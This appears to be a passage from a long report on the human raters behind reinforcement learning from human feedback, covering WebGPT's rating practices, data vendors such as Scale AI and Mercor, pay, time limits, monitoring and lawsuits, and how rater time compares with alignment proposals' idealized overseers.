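| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Quality and variety of their conversations | With researchers: about 63% |

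In a later online exchange, a critic of RLHF described the method in practice as crowdworkers thinking about each item for a few seconds. One of WebGPT's authors replied that this was mostly wrong and gave WebGPT as a counterexample. Its raters were educated, had a 17-page manual, completed a trial that was checked by hand, and spent ten minutes on each comparison. The author said that most of the difficulty in RLHF is getting people to reward the right thing on a large enough scale. By the author's account, the steps that made WebGPT's data collection different from the critic's description took about a third of the project's effort, or two-thirds including the work of making the model cite sources for raters to check.

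The critic withdrew the word "seconds" and agreed that the difference mattered, but kept the conclusion. The critic's revised claim was that raters had perhaps half an hour of training and thought about each item for a few minutes. The critic saw little difference between contractors from Upwork or Scale and workers on Mechanical Turk, many of whom also have degrees and long instructions to follow.

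The author was right about the facts. Ten minutes is about a hundred times as long as a few seconds, and since WebGPT's trial lasted a few hours, even the revised estimate of half an hour of training is too low for that project. But one project can't establish what was typical, and the author accepted that some RLHF research used much weaker feedback, mainly when studying something else. The critic concluded that people who know little about the context and spend a few minutes on each item can't be relied on to recognize good behavior in a much more capable system. That conclusion didn't depend on the difference between seconds and minutes. The project's figures don't refute it, because WebGPT's raters were comparing short answers with the sources in front of them.

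How far ten minutes falls short depends on the proposal. Christiano's overseer had a few hours, but the judges in Irving and Askell's informal debates had only 15 or 20 minutes, not much longer than a WebGPT rater took to compare two answers. For that kind of debate, a judge's failure to understand the dispute seems a more serious problem than a shortage of time.

### Less detail since 2022

OpenAI thanked raters by name in its WebGPT and InstructGPT papers. Few developers could do that today. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms over a year, more than a thousand times the size of the InstructGPT team. That figure and the Claude Opus 4.8 clause on outside platforms show the size and scope of the operation, but outsiders can't use them to work out how long a rater spends on a label or how often a second rater would have chosen differently.

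Developers appear to disclose less about their raters than they once did, at least in the details needed to compare a rater with an idealized overseer. When Coyne surveyed the field for a 2026 conference, the examples of how developers had chosen and instructed their raters came from the same OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind papers of 2019 to 2022. Even in the published accounts, Coyne found that developers often explained their choices only partly or not at all. Lambert has likewise remarked on the opacity of preference data.

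Developers now disclose less about their raters, though a developer may train and pay them better than OpenAI did in 2021 and keep the details from competitors. The figures of ten minutes per comparison and 73% agreement may no longer describe the work, because they come from small teams. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because that made it easier for researchers to talk with raters who were doing the task full-time. When a developer uses tens of thousands of raters, its researchers can't know each one, and vendors do much of the hiring, training and checking.

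## Which companies supply the raters, and how does a task reach one?

Raters on OpenAI's summary project could ask a researcher about a confusing comparison. Raters who work through a large vendor today often don't know which company the researchers work for. They get their tasks, instructions and pay from the vendor, so what they learn about the purpose of the work depends on the vendor.

### Four kinds of vendor

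Outsourcing firms hire raters into managed teams, which may serve one client for years. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's AI products. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that their pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for specialists, and raters estimated that there were almost 2,000 specialists. The Canadian firm Telus bought the AI division of Lionbridge, one of the vendors for OpenAI's summary project. Appen, an Australian company that claims to have more than a million contractors, got about 30% of its revenue from Google in 2023 and lost the contract in early 2024.

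Sama's workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI to train a program to detect such text. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. A developer's spending on human judgment is therefore a poor guide to what the workers earn.

Managed teams give raters time to get to know their supervisors. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed Deniz, a consultant who spent two years on a team of 30 at Yandex, the Russian search company, which also sells rating work. Yandex pays experts much less than the American brokers do but has a reputation for stable projects and capable team leaders. Deniz trusted his team leader, but the whole team then learned by email that the project was over.

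An open task platform takes applications from a much wider public, tests the applicants, and lets those who pass pick up tasks when any are available. Scale AI runs two such platforms, Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI runs DataAnnotation. Both companies advertise their workers' credentials. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 workers with university degrees, and Surge says its workers include lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records.

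Brokers recruit people from specific professions for individual projects. Mercor, the best known, started in 2023 as a hiring service that matched engineers abroad with American companies. Its first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. Mercor then changed its business because so many AI companies asked it for professionals to produce training data. Turing and micro1 do similar work. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, added a program in 2025 that places its users in AI training projects.

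The fourth kind of vendor is a research panel such as Prolific, a British company that finds participants for studies. A panel can select a group that resembles a population, which suits a developer that wants to know what the public thinks. But Prolific has also moved toward specialists, who now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

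These kinds of vendor overlap. A broker may recruit a lawyer individually and then have her compete for tasks in a shared queue. Vendors also recruit workers through one another. FeedBagel's *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom* reports that Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024, so an engineer's judgment could pass through two companies before it reached a developer.

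| Kind of vendor | Known clients | Size | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing firms | Google (GlobalLogic, and Appen until 2024); OpenAI (Sama, until 2022) | More than a million contractors (Appen's claim) | $16 to $21 at GlobalLogic and $1.32 to $2 at Sama (press reports) |
| Open task platforms | Meta and Nvidia (Scale); OpenAI (Surge, and formerly Scale) | More than 700,000 graduates (Scale's claim) | From $20 on DataAnnotation (its own advertisements) |
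| Brokers of professionals | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Mercor); Nvidia (Mercor and Turing) | Five million experts (Mercor's claim) | From $45 for copywriting to $400 for some lawyers (recruiters' advertisements) |
| Research panels | Universities and companies that run studies | More than 200,000 participants (Prolific's claim) | At least $8 (Prolific's rules) |

The vendors' own figures can be misleading. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, wrote that its network had more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". That can't be the number working at any one time. Mercor gave a figure of about 30,000 professionals a week to the journalist Josh Dzieza, whose article *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) was published by The Verge and New York Magazine.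 Mercor also says that it accepts only 1% to 2% of its talent pool. If the five million are the pool, it has accepted 50,000 to 100,000 people, which is much closer to the weekly figure.

Revenue offers a rough check on the advertised pay. Citing financial documents, Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. This is gross revenue, which includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, according to the research firm Sacra. Divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks, it comes to about $790 per person per week, before Mercor takes its share. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than eight hours of work. The number of people at work surely changed during those months, but the calculation suggests that few of them earned $100 an hour full-time.

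### Why developers turned to professionals

In Dzieza's account, the industry had begun to worry by early 2025 that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become very good at sounding intelligent but were still not reliable enough for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because running code shows whether it works, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create one, developers have together paid billions of dollars to professionals who write down what makes work in their field good.

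By November 2025, recruits came from a wide range of fields. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to teach its models entry-level Wall Street work, and Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing were looking for bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and paid some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. A year later, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) treats rates of $100 or more as a trend.

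These rates attract attention, and they apply to scarce skills. One of Dzieza's interviewees answered an advertisement for copywriters that offered pay starting at $45. Vendors could also draw on a weak job market. In August 2025 Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%.

The shift brings raters closer to the idealized overseer in subject knowledge. For a question like Irving and Askell's malpractice example, a developer can now hire both a doctor and a lawyer. But raters need more than subject knowledge to understand a question. A lawyer judging an answer about a lease also needs to know whether the answer is meant for a tenant or another lawyer.

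### A vendor knows what its clients are working on

A vendor can learn a lot about a developer's plans from the work it orders. The tasks show what the developer's models still do badly, and the instructions show how the developer wants them to behave. Two events have tested how far developers trust vendors with this information.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Several of Scale's largest customers were Meta's competitors. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, the largest of these customers, planned to cut ties. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale too, but said it had started to cut back months earlier because it wanted more specialized data. Other vendors stood to gain the work that Scale was losing.

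The other event was a theft. At the end of March 2026 Mercor disclosed that it was among thousands of companies affected when hackers put malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. A group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the samples included material from Slack, the messaging service that Mercor uses to run its projects, and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor hired outside investigators but would not say whether anyone had taken or misused customers' data.

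Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reported in early April that Meta had indefinitely stopped all its work with Mercor after a data breach. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating too. Futurism argued that the companies were more worried about their training methods than about the contractors.

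The breach also affected contractors, who had brought at least seven class actions by April 23, one of them on behalf of more than 40,000 people. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists the data that the plaintiffs believe the hackers obtained: recordings of job interviews, facial biometrics, and screenshots of workers' computers. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared with its clients what it learned from monitoring those computers, and that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complied with the law. If the allegation about training material is true, developers who paid for a professional's judgment may sometimes have received the work of that person's former employer.

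A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause in April, and neither company appears to have said whether it has ended. Mercor's business did not suffer much. Its gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year by June, about double the rate from earlier in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its October 2025 valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Developers seem to have tolerated a leak more readily than a competitor as part-owner, or perhaps they had few other places to find so many professionals.

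One of the investors was Nvidia, which also buys Mercor's data for its Nemotron models. Its position looks a little like Meta's at Scale, but its stake is much smaller. The whole $750 million bought less than 4% of Mercor, and Nvidia shared the round with more than a dozen other investors. Mercor's existing customers have more influence over it. Weinberg and Hornstein found that about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. A vendor with so few buyers would find it hard to refuse when one of them wants a task done faster or a project stopped.

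### How a task reaches a rater

The rater whom Dzieza calls Katya was a journalist and then worked in content marketing until AI took over much of that work. She saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The link led to a different company, Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and went through with it.

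Melvin had apparently read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. Mercor built an early version of this interviewer in 2023 for structured video assessments of about 20 minutes. Several vendors now usually recruit raters through automated interviews, and Bianet describes systems that also analyze an applicant's pace, pronunciation and filler words. In 2022, OpenAI instead tested applicants on sample labels. An interview can show whether someone knows a field and talks well about it, but it tests less directly whether they can tell a good answer from a slightly worse one.

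Weeks after the interview, Mercor sent Katya an offer. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install software that monitored her computer. Then a manager added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already at work. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A task took several hours. Other workers reviewed the finished work before it went to a developer whom the managers called only "the client". Nobody told Katya who the client was or what the project was for.

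She liked the work, which she said felt like a real job. After two days the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. The introductory video call for her next project was at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the offer. On this project she rated real people's conversations with a chatbot on criteria such as whether it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

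With each step away from the developer, people know less about what a rater's judgment is for. The developer knows which model the data is for and what it hopes to improve. The vendor knows the client, has the order and holds a great deal of information about the raters. The managers who deal with raters may know much less. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria, working for a broker on a leading developer's project, said her team leaders seemed not to know from one day to the next whether it would continue. They rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changed guidelines, and some had put "No DMs!" or "Don't tag me!" on their profiles. The reviewer sees the rater's finished work and the criteria but, like the rater, can't ask the user what they wanted.

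Mercor had about 200 employees in the United States in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, compared with some 30,000 professionals at work each week. Some project managers may be contractors, so these figures don't give the ratio of supervisors to raters. Still, the arrangement is very different from the one for InstructGPT, where OpenAI used a small team.

### "The client"

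Raters are deliberately not told who the client is. Projects have code names, and raters who work out the client's identity may not tell anyone, including their colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement that Dzieza saw, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Raters are so afraid of breaking these rules that in public forums they invent code names for the code names, such as Poe for a project called Raven.

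They have to guess the rest. Some of Dzieza's interviewees spent days inventing the files of an imaginary company that other people would later use to test a model. One team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", so its members supposed that hundreds or even thousands of others were doing the same. A former online tutor named Ernest listened to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. He thought he might be helping an AI system to converse more naturally.

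Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret. A rater who knows which company's model wrote an answer may favor it or mark it down, and experimenters routinely hide such facts from judges. Avoiding this bias requires hiding only the answer's source, so developers can still tell raters who the user is and what the label will be used for.

Katya's second project shows why that information matters. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing their English. Correcting a user's grammar might help someone who was practicing but annoy someone who only wanted an answer. In recursive reward modeling, the overseer is the user and would know which applied, whereas Katya had only the transcript and the criteria.

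Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how independent one developer's ratings are from another's. Raters move between vendors. In an essay that Longreads recommended, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. A rater like her could judge answers for two competing developers in the same month without knowing it, and both models would learn from her habits and blind spots.

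Foody writes that Mercor now also serves ordinary companies that want to train their own models, and that they draw on the same network of experts as the big developers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An American engineer might object to working for a Chinese developer or a particular American company, but would have no reliable way to find out whether they were doing so unless Mercor changes its practice.

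## How much time do raters have, and how are they paid?

OpenAI paid the raters on its early projects by the hour and, for WebGPT, published how long a comparison took. Vendors now decide how much time most raters get and how much they are paid, and publish little beyond their advertised pay rates. Outsiders learn about these conditions mainly from raters who answered a survey, talked to a journalist or joined a lawsuit. People with a grievance are more likely to do any of these, so the evidence is more reliable on whether certain conditions exist than on how common they are.

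### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed account of raters' conditions in the United States. It was produced by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

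Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. About a fifth of respondents were independent contractors, who earned nearly as much per hour as the full-time employees. But contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries at work. A quarter of all respondents relied on public assistance.

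These wages cover only part of the time raters spend at their computers. Two-thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. More than half of respondents were not paid for qualifying tests, and 56% of the contractors were not paid for training.

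AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study that found something similar among workers in the Global South. Respondents spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on a platform, and 7.8 of those hours (34%) were unpaid, compared with 22% for the American who waits eight hours.

Many raters also have a time target, which vendors call the average estimated time (AET). In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet one, and more than half of these (at least a third of the whole sample) said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped a task or passed it to someone else because they had too little time, and 33% did so every week.

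Respondents often didn't know what counted as good work. Only 14% said their employer had stated completely clearly what they had to do to stay in good standing. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had no business expertise. When workers appealed such decisions, managers often told them to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead. Respondents also received tasks they weren't trained for, 46% of them several times a week or more. The study's summary makes this problem look worse by reporting that 87% regularly received such tasks, a figure that includes people to whom it happened about once a month.

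The survey isn't representative of all raters. Its 160 respondents weren't chosen at random, and one of the two organizations was trying to unionize raters at GlobalLogic at the time. The sample covers only the United States and includes content moderators and writers as well as people who rate a model's answers. Some findings are based on very few people. For example, only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them (73%) believed they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage. The write-up is also careless in places, such as when it calls 31% "nearly a quarter". OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters, in which nearly everyone who replied called the pay fair, was biased in the opposite direction because the raters were answering their client.

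### Five minutes for a task

One Telus rater, who checks whether YouTube videos break the rules, said in an interview that the system may allow five minutes for a three-hour video, and that a rater who takes ten minutes is paid for five. This limit is a time cap, the longest time a vendor pays for on a task. Telus raters reported earning $14 an hour, which was 25 cents above Missouri's minimum wage. At that rate, a rater who works ten minutes under a five-minute cap earns $1.17, or $7 an hour.

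A former worker on Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects, a task expired when its maximum time ran out, and the rater was paid nothing for the time spent on it. In adversarial testing, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. The same worker described other projects where tasks were expected to take five minutes, even though some required reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback.

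Google's raters have worked under similar time limits for years. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report on contractors at Appen and Accenture who rated Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. In one type of task, they saw a question, the chatbot's answer, and a few sentences with their sources. Google warned them in the instructions that the answers might misrepresent those sources or add information that wasn't in them. The raters sometimes had only three minutes to rate an answer.

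GlobalLogic supplies raters for Gemini, some of them through subcontracted staffing firms. One rater, employed by the subcontractor Digitive, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day with five minutes per task and feels like "a factory worker for knowledge". Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said in a video interview that managers had told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. Proper research might have taken an hour, but with Gemini they could finish in five minutes.

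*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that GlobalLogic's "super raters", most of whom have a master's degree or a doctorate, started at only a few dollars an hour more than generalists. People who came through staffing agencies made about two-thirds of what their coworkers did. GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbade them to ask one another too many questions. Even OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about pairs of summaries much less than 97% of the time before discussing them. A 97% target may be realistic for spotting banned images, but on questions of taste, a rater who works alone could reach it only by learning to predict the judgments of the person who checks the work.

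GlobalLogic declined to comment on Fraizer's article. Google replied that the raters are employees of Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, which is responsible for their working conditions. That is true of their contracts, but Google's choice of vendor can still affect how much time they have. Another Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, at a meeting, the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down because they hadn't won the project yet. If vendors compete on speed, a developer can end up with hurried raters without setting a time limit. OpenAI told AFP that it takes action for breach of contract when its conditions aren't met, which shows that a client can write working conditions into its contracts.

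### Sudden changes on expert projects

Professionals who work through brokers earn more and usually have longer tasks, but some have run into the same kind of limit. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria at first enjoyed watching her earnings grow on a dashboard. Then the client drastically cut the time for each task, and tasks that ran over earned nothing. The number of people on the project also tripled, and they claimed new tasks within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total and spent many more unpaid hours refreshing the page. She suspected that the client had deliberately overstaffed the project so that no task would sit idle.

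Raters' pay can change as abruptly as the time they are given. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes a November 2025 accusation that Mercor dismissed contractors from a project and then offered them another at a much lower hourly rate. A contractor who refuses such an offer has no other income from Mercor while waiting for a better one.

Projects also end without warning, as Katya's and Deniz's did. In Dzieza's article, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese, Katya says she had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. When Mercor offered her another project a few days later, she worked until she had to sleep, because she expected that one to end suddenly too. In a sense, a person rating conversations in the middle of the night has as much time as she wants, but she isn't using it in the way assumed in alignment proposals.

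Employees of outsourcing firms have little more security. Fraizer reports that the number of raters at GlobalLogic fell from about 1,800 in January 2025 to 1,400 by May, and that some learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working. AFP reports that the company dismissed almost 250 more in September, after several had complained about differences in pay. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, usually without pay. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged violation that nobody explained. The worker wrote to a manager, who got the account restored.

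There is also evidence that some raters are paid well. PYMNTS found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, about 27 times the median wage in the survey of data workers. Katya thought her first project paid well. Bianet reports that while some people burn out and leave, others thrive on flexible, highly paid work in a poor job market.

Flexibility matters to low-paid raters too. A third of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring for a child ruled out an ordinary workplace. One had caught COVID three times while working on a campus and moved to online work to avoid catching it again. A Telus rater in Virginia called the pay "abysmal" but thought the job could be perfect if the company fixed a few things.

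### Recording the screen

Vendors that pay by time or enforce time limits have a reason to measure how long raters work, and some measure much more. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people who work on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file was detailed enough to replay a whole work session as a video.

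Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports the company's statement that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. Some projects use a separate tool that records time and screen activity, which workers must agree to and switch on themselves. Scale also said that workers know their rate before they accept a task. This only partly answers the complaint that pay is unpredictable, since a worker who knows the rate may still not know whether the task can be finished within its time limit.

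Outlier published terms for its screen monitoring in August 2026. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* reports that on selected projects the software takes about one screenshot a minute, and sometimes video, while a worker is sharing the screen. Outlier warns that the images may include private messages and other people's information. The article adds that this tool is separate from the trackers in the complaints and doesn't apply to everyone on the platform.

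Monitoring can catch raters who bill for hours they spent on something else, which helps honest raters if it keeps clients willing to pay by the hour. But keystrokes and mouse movements are a poor measure of judgment, because a rater who has stopped to think looks the same as one who has left the room. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, contractors at Accenture who write help pages for Google won a union contract in 2024 that prohibits keystroke and mouse monitoring.

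### Are raters employees?

Many of the lawsuits over these conditions depend on whether raters are employees or independent contractors. An American employer generally has to pay employees at least the minimum wage for all the hours they work, so it can't refuse to pay for work past a time limit. In California, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A vendor that only sells ratings would struggle to show that rating is outside its usual business.

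Steve McKinney, who had worked on Outlier, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce their pay. It also alleged that Scale docked pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates and moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice.

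Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in such cases, says the money is for people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The firm takes the settlement as a sign of how hard California's test is for a company like Scale to pass. That may be right, but Scale settled without admitting liability, so no court has decided whether its raters were employees.

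The federal Department of Labor closed an investigation of Scale in May 2025, and the company said it was pleased (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). On the same day, a former employee named Chloe Agape sued Scale and the staffing firm HireArt for wage theft, according to Gazetteer SF. She had started as a contractor, then held an hourly job and later a salaried one, so her case isn't only about contractors.

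Other vendors face similar claims. Bianet reports class actions accusing Surge AI of wage theft and of treating employees as contractors. Futurism counts three class actions against Mercor over contractor status in the seven months before its data breach, separate from the privacy suits that followed. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a case filed in California on behalf of thousands of college students and others who trained AI models. These are all allegations, and courts may never rule on them if the suits settle.

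The European Union has tried to settle the question with its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. The directive also bars platforms from collecting data about private conversations, or any data while a person isn't working or offering to work.

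These rules cover anyone who does platform work in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, so they can apply to an American vendor. They do not cover a rater in Kenya or Ohio. They also do not specify how much time a rater should get to compare two answers, although a rater who gained employee status could claim at least the minimum wage in most member states.

### Raters' minutes and the overseer's hours

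The table compares these reported times with the times that alignment researchers have stated or used. Vendors have not published comparable figures, so each row is a single case, not an industry average.

| Task | Time per task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one of Bard's answers against its sources | As little as 3 minutes | Popular Science |
| Checking a YouTube video at Telus | 5 minutes paid | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
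| Checking facts for GlobalLogic | 5 minutes | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Comparing two of WebGPT's answers | About 10 minutes on average | Nakano and colleagues |
| Provoking a model on Outlier | Up to 2 hours | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Writing a question, an ideal answer and criteria for Mercor | Several hours | 凤凰网 |
| Judging an informal debate | 15 to 20 minutes | Irving and Askell |
| Rating an action as Christiano's overseer | A few hours | Christiano |

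Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, learned from workers that the platform had paid a bonus of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who never stopped would have just over seven minutes per task, and one who took eight hours off would have less than five.

If Christiano's "few hours" means three, his overseer has 36 times as long as a rater with five minutes. The judges in Irving and Askell's trials had three or four times as long as that rater. Many adults read about 240 words a minute, so reading two 400-word answers would take more than three of the rater's five minutes, leaving less than two to check anything and decide. That may be enough time to notice a rude reply, but it is not enough to find an error in a tax calculation.

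Expert work such as Katya's first project gives raters an amount of time much closer to the overseer's, though much of that time went into writing. Raters are therefore shortest of time on quick comparisons and checks, unless clients cut the time for expert tasks as they did for Victoria's.

Short sessions aren't necessarily a problem. Debate and HCH both rely on them, but they first reduce a large question to one that a person can settle in the time available. The Telus rater with five minutes for a three-hour video gets the whole question at once and can watch less than 3% of the video.

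Under a cap, raters aren't paid for the extra minutes they spend on a hard task, and where tasks expire, they may lose the pay for all the time they spent on it. Without these limits, an average of five minutes could even be generous, because raters could spend one minute on an easy comparison and half an hour on a hard one, as the name "average estimated time" suggests.

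## What do piece rates, quotas and audits reward?

Suppose a vendor pays $5 per comparison. A rater who spends 25 minutes checking both answers earns $12 an hour, while one who guesses after 5 minutes and takes another task earns $60 an hour. Both submit only a choice between two answers, so the vendor can't tell from the label who checked.

A fixed price per task is a piece rate, so every extra minute of thought lowers a rater's hourly earnings. Hourly pay with a cap on paid time per task has a milder effect. At $20 an hour with a 15-minute cap, a rater loses nothing by thinking for the full 15 minutes and is unpaid only after that. If the task also expires at the cap, a rater who guesses in the fourteenth minute gets most of the $5 instead of nothing. A cap therefore discourages care on the tasks that take longest, which are probably the hard ones, rather than on every task.

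The guesser earns $60 an hour only if another task is always available. If the next one appears only after ten minutes, the guesser is back to $20 an hour and has gained only a rest. Many raters spend hours each week waiting, which should weaken the temptation to rush. But on a project like Victoria's, where people claimed new tasks within seconds, whoever finishes first has the best chance of getting the next one.

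Many raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found their time targets too short for accurate work, but their answers don't show how much accuracy fell. The psychological studies of time pressure that Irving and colleagues cited had mixed results.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the developer, or the vendor acting for it) pays the agent (the rater) for labels whose quality depends on effort that the principal can't observe. The developer can't judge raters by the finished model either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers pool each rater's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a better or worse model back to a particular rater.

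### The share of tasks judged with care

Liu, Wang and colleagues put a number on care. In their model, a rater judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, the actual label is A with probability

P(label A) = 0.5 + θ(p - 0.5)

If careful raters choose A 90% of the time on a given pair, then 90% of the labels favor A with full care (θ = 1), 70% with half care (θ = 0.5), and 50% with no care (θ = 0). Carelessness therefore makes a clear preference look weaker. For instance, a 73% majority for A could come from raters who would all choose A when paying attention, but who paid attention only 46% of the time.

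The coin is the least realistic part of this model. Several of the same researchers offer an alternative in a companion paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. There θ shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-θ(r_A - r_B)))

A rater with θ = 0.5 now behaves as if every difference between answers were half its real size. If a fully careful rater would choose A 90% of the time, this rater chooses it 75% of the time. That seems more like a person who skims, because the rater still notices large differences but misses small ones.

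Neither version describes a rater who saves time with a rule of thumb, such as picking the longer answer. OpenAI's early raters seem to have used another, picking the summary with copied sentences. Errors from such rules don't cancel out as random errors do.

Both versions also assume that raters choose how careful to be. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels also come from exhaustion and lack of expertise, and they don't assume that raters have bad intentions. Some raters do cheat, and the companion paper quotes an Outlier worker, who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 there, complaining about people who tried to scam the system and then protested when they weren't paid. A bonus might make a rater who cheats more careful, but it won't give raters expertise they lack, such as knowledge of tax law.

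### A bonus for passing 20 questions

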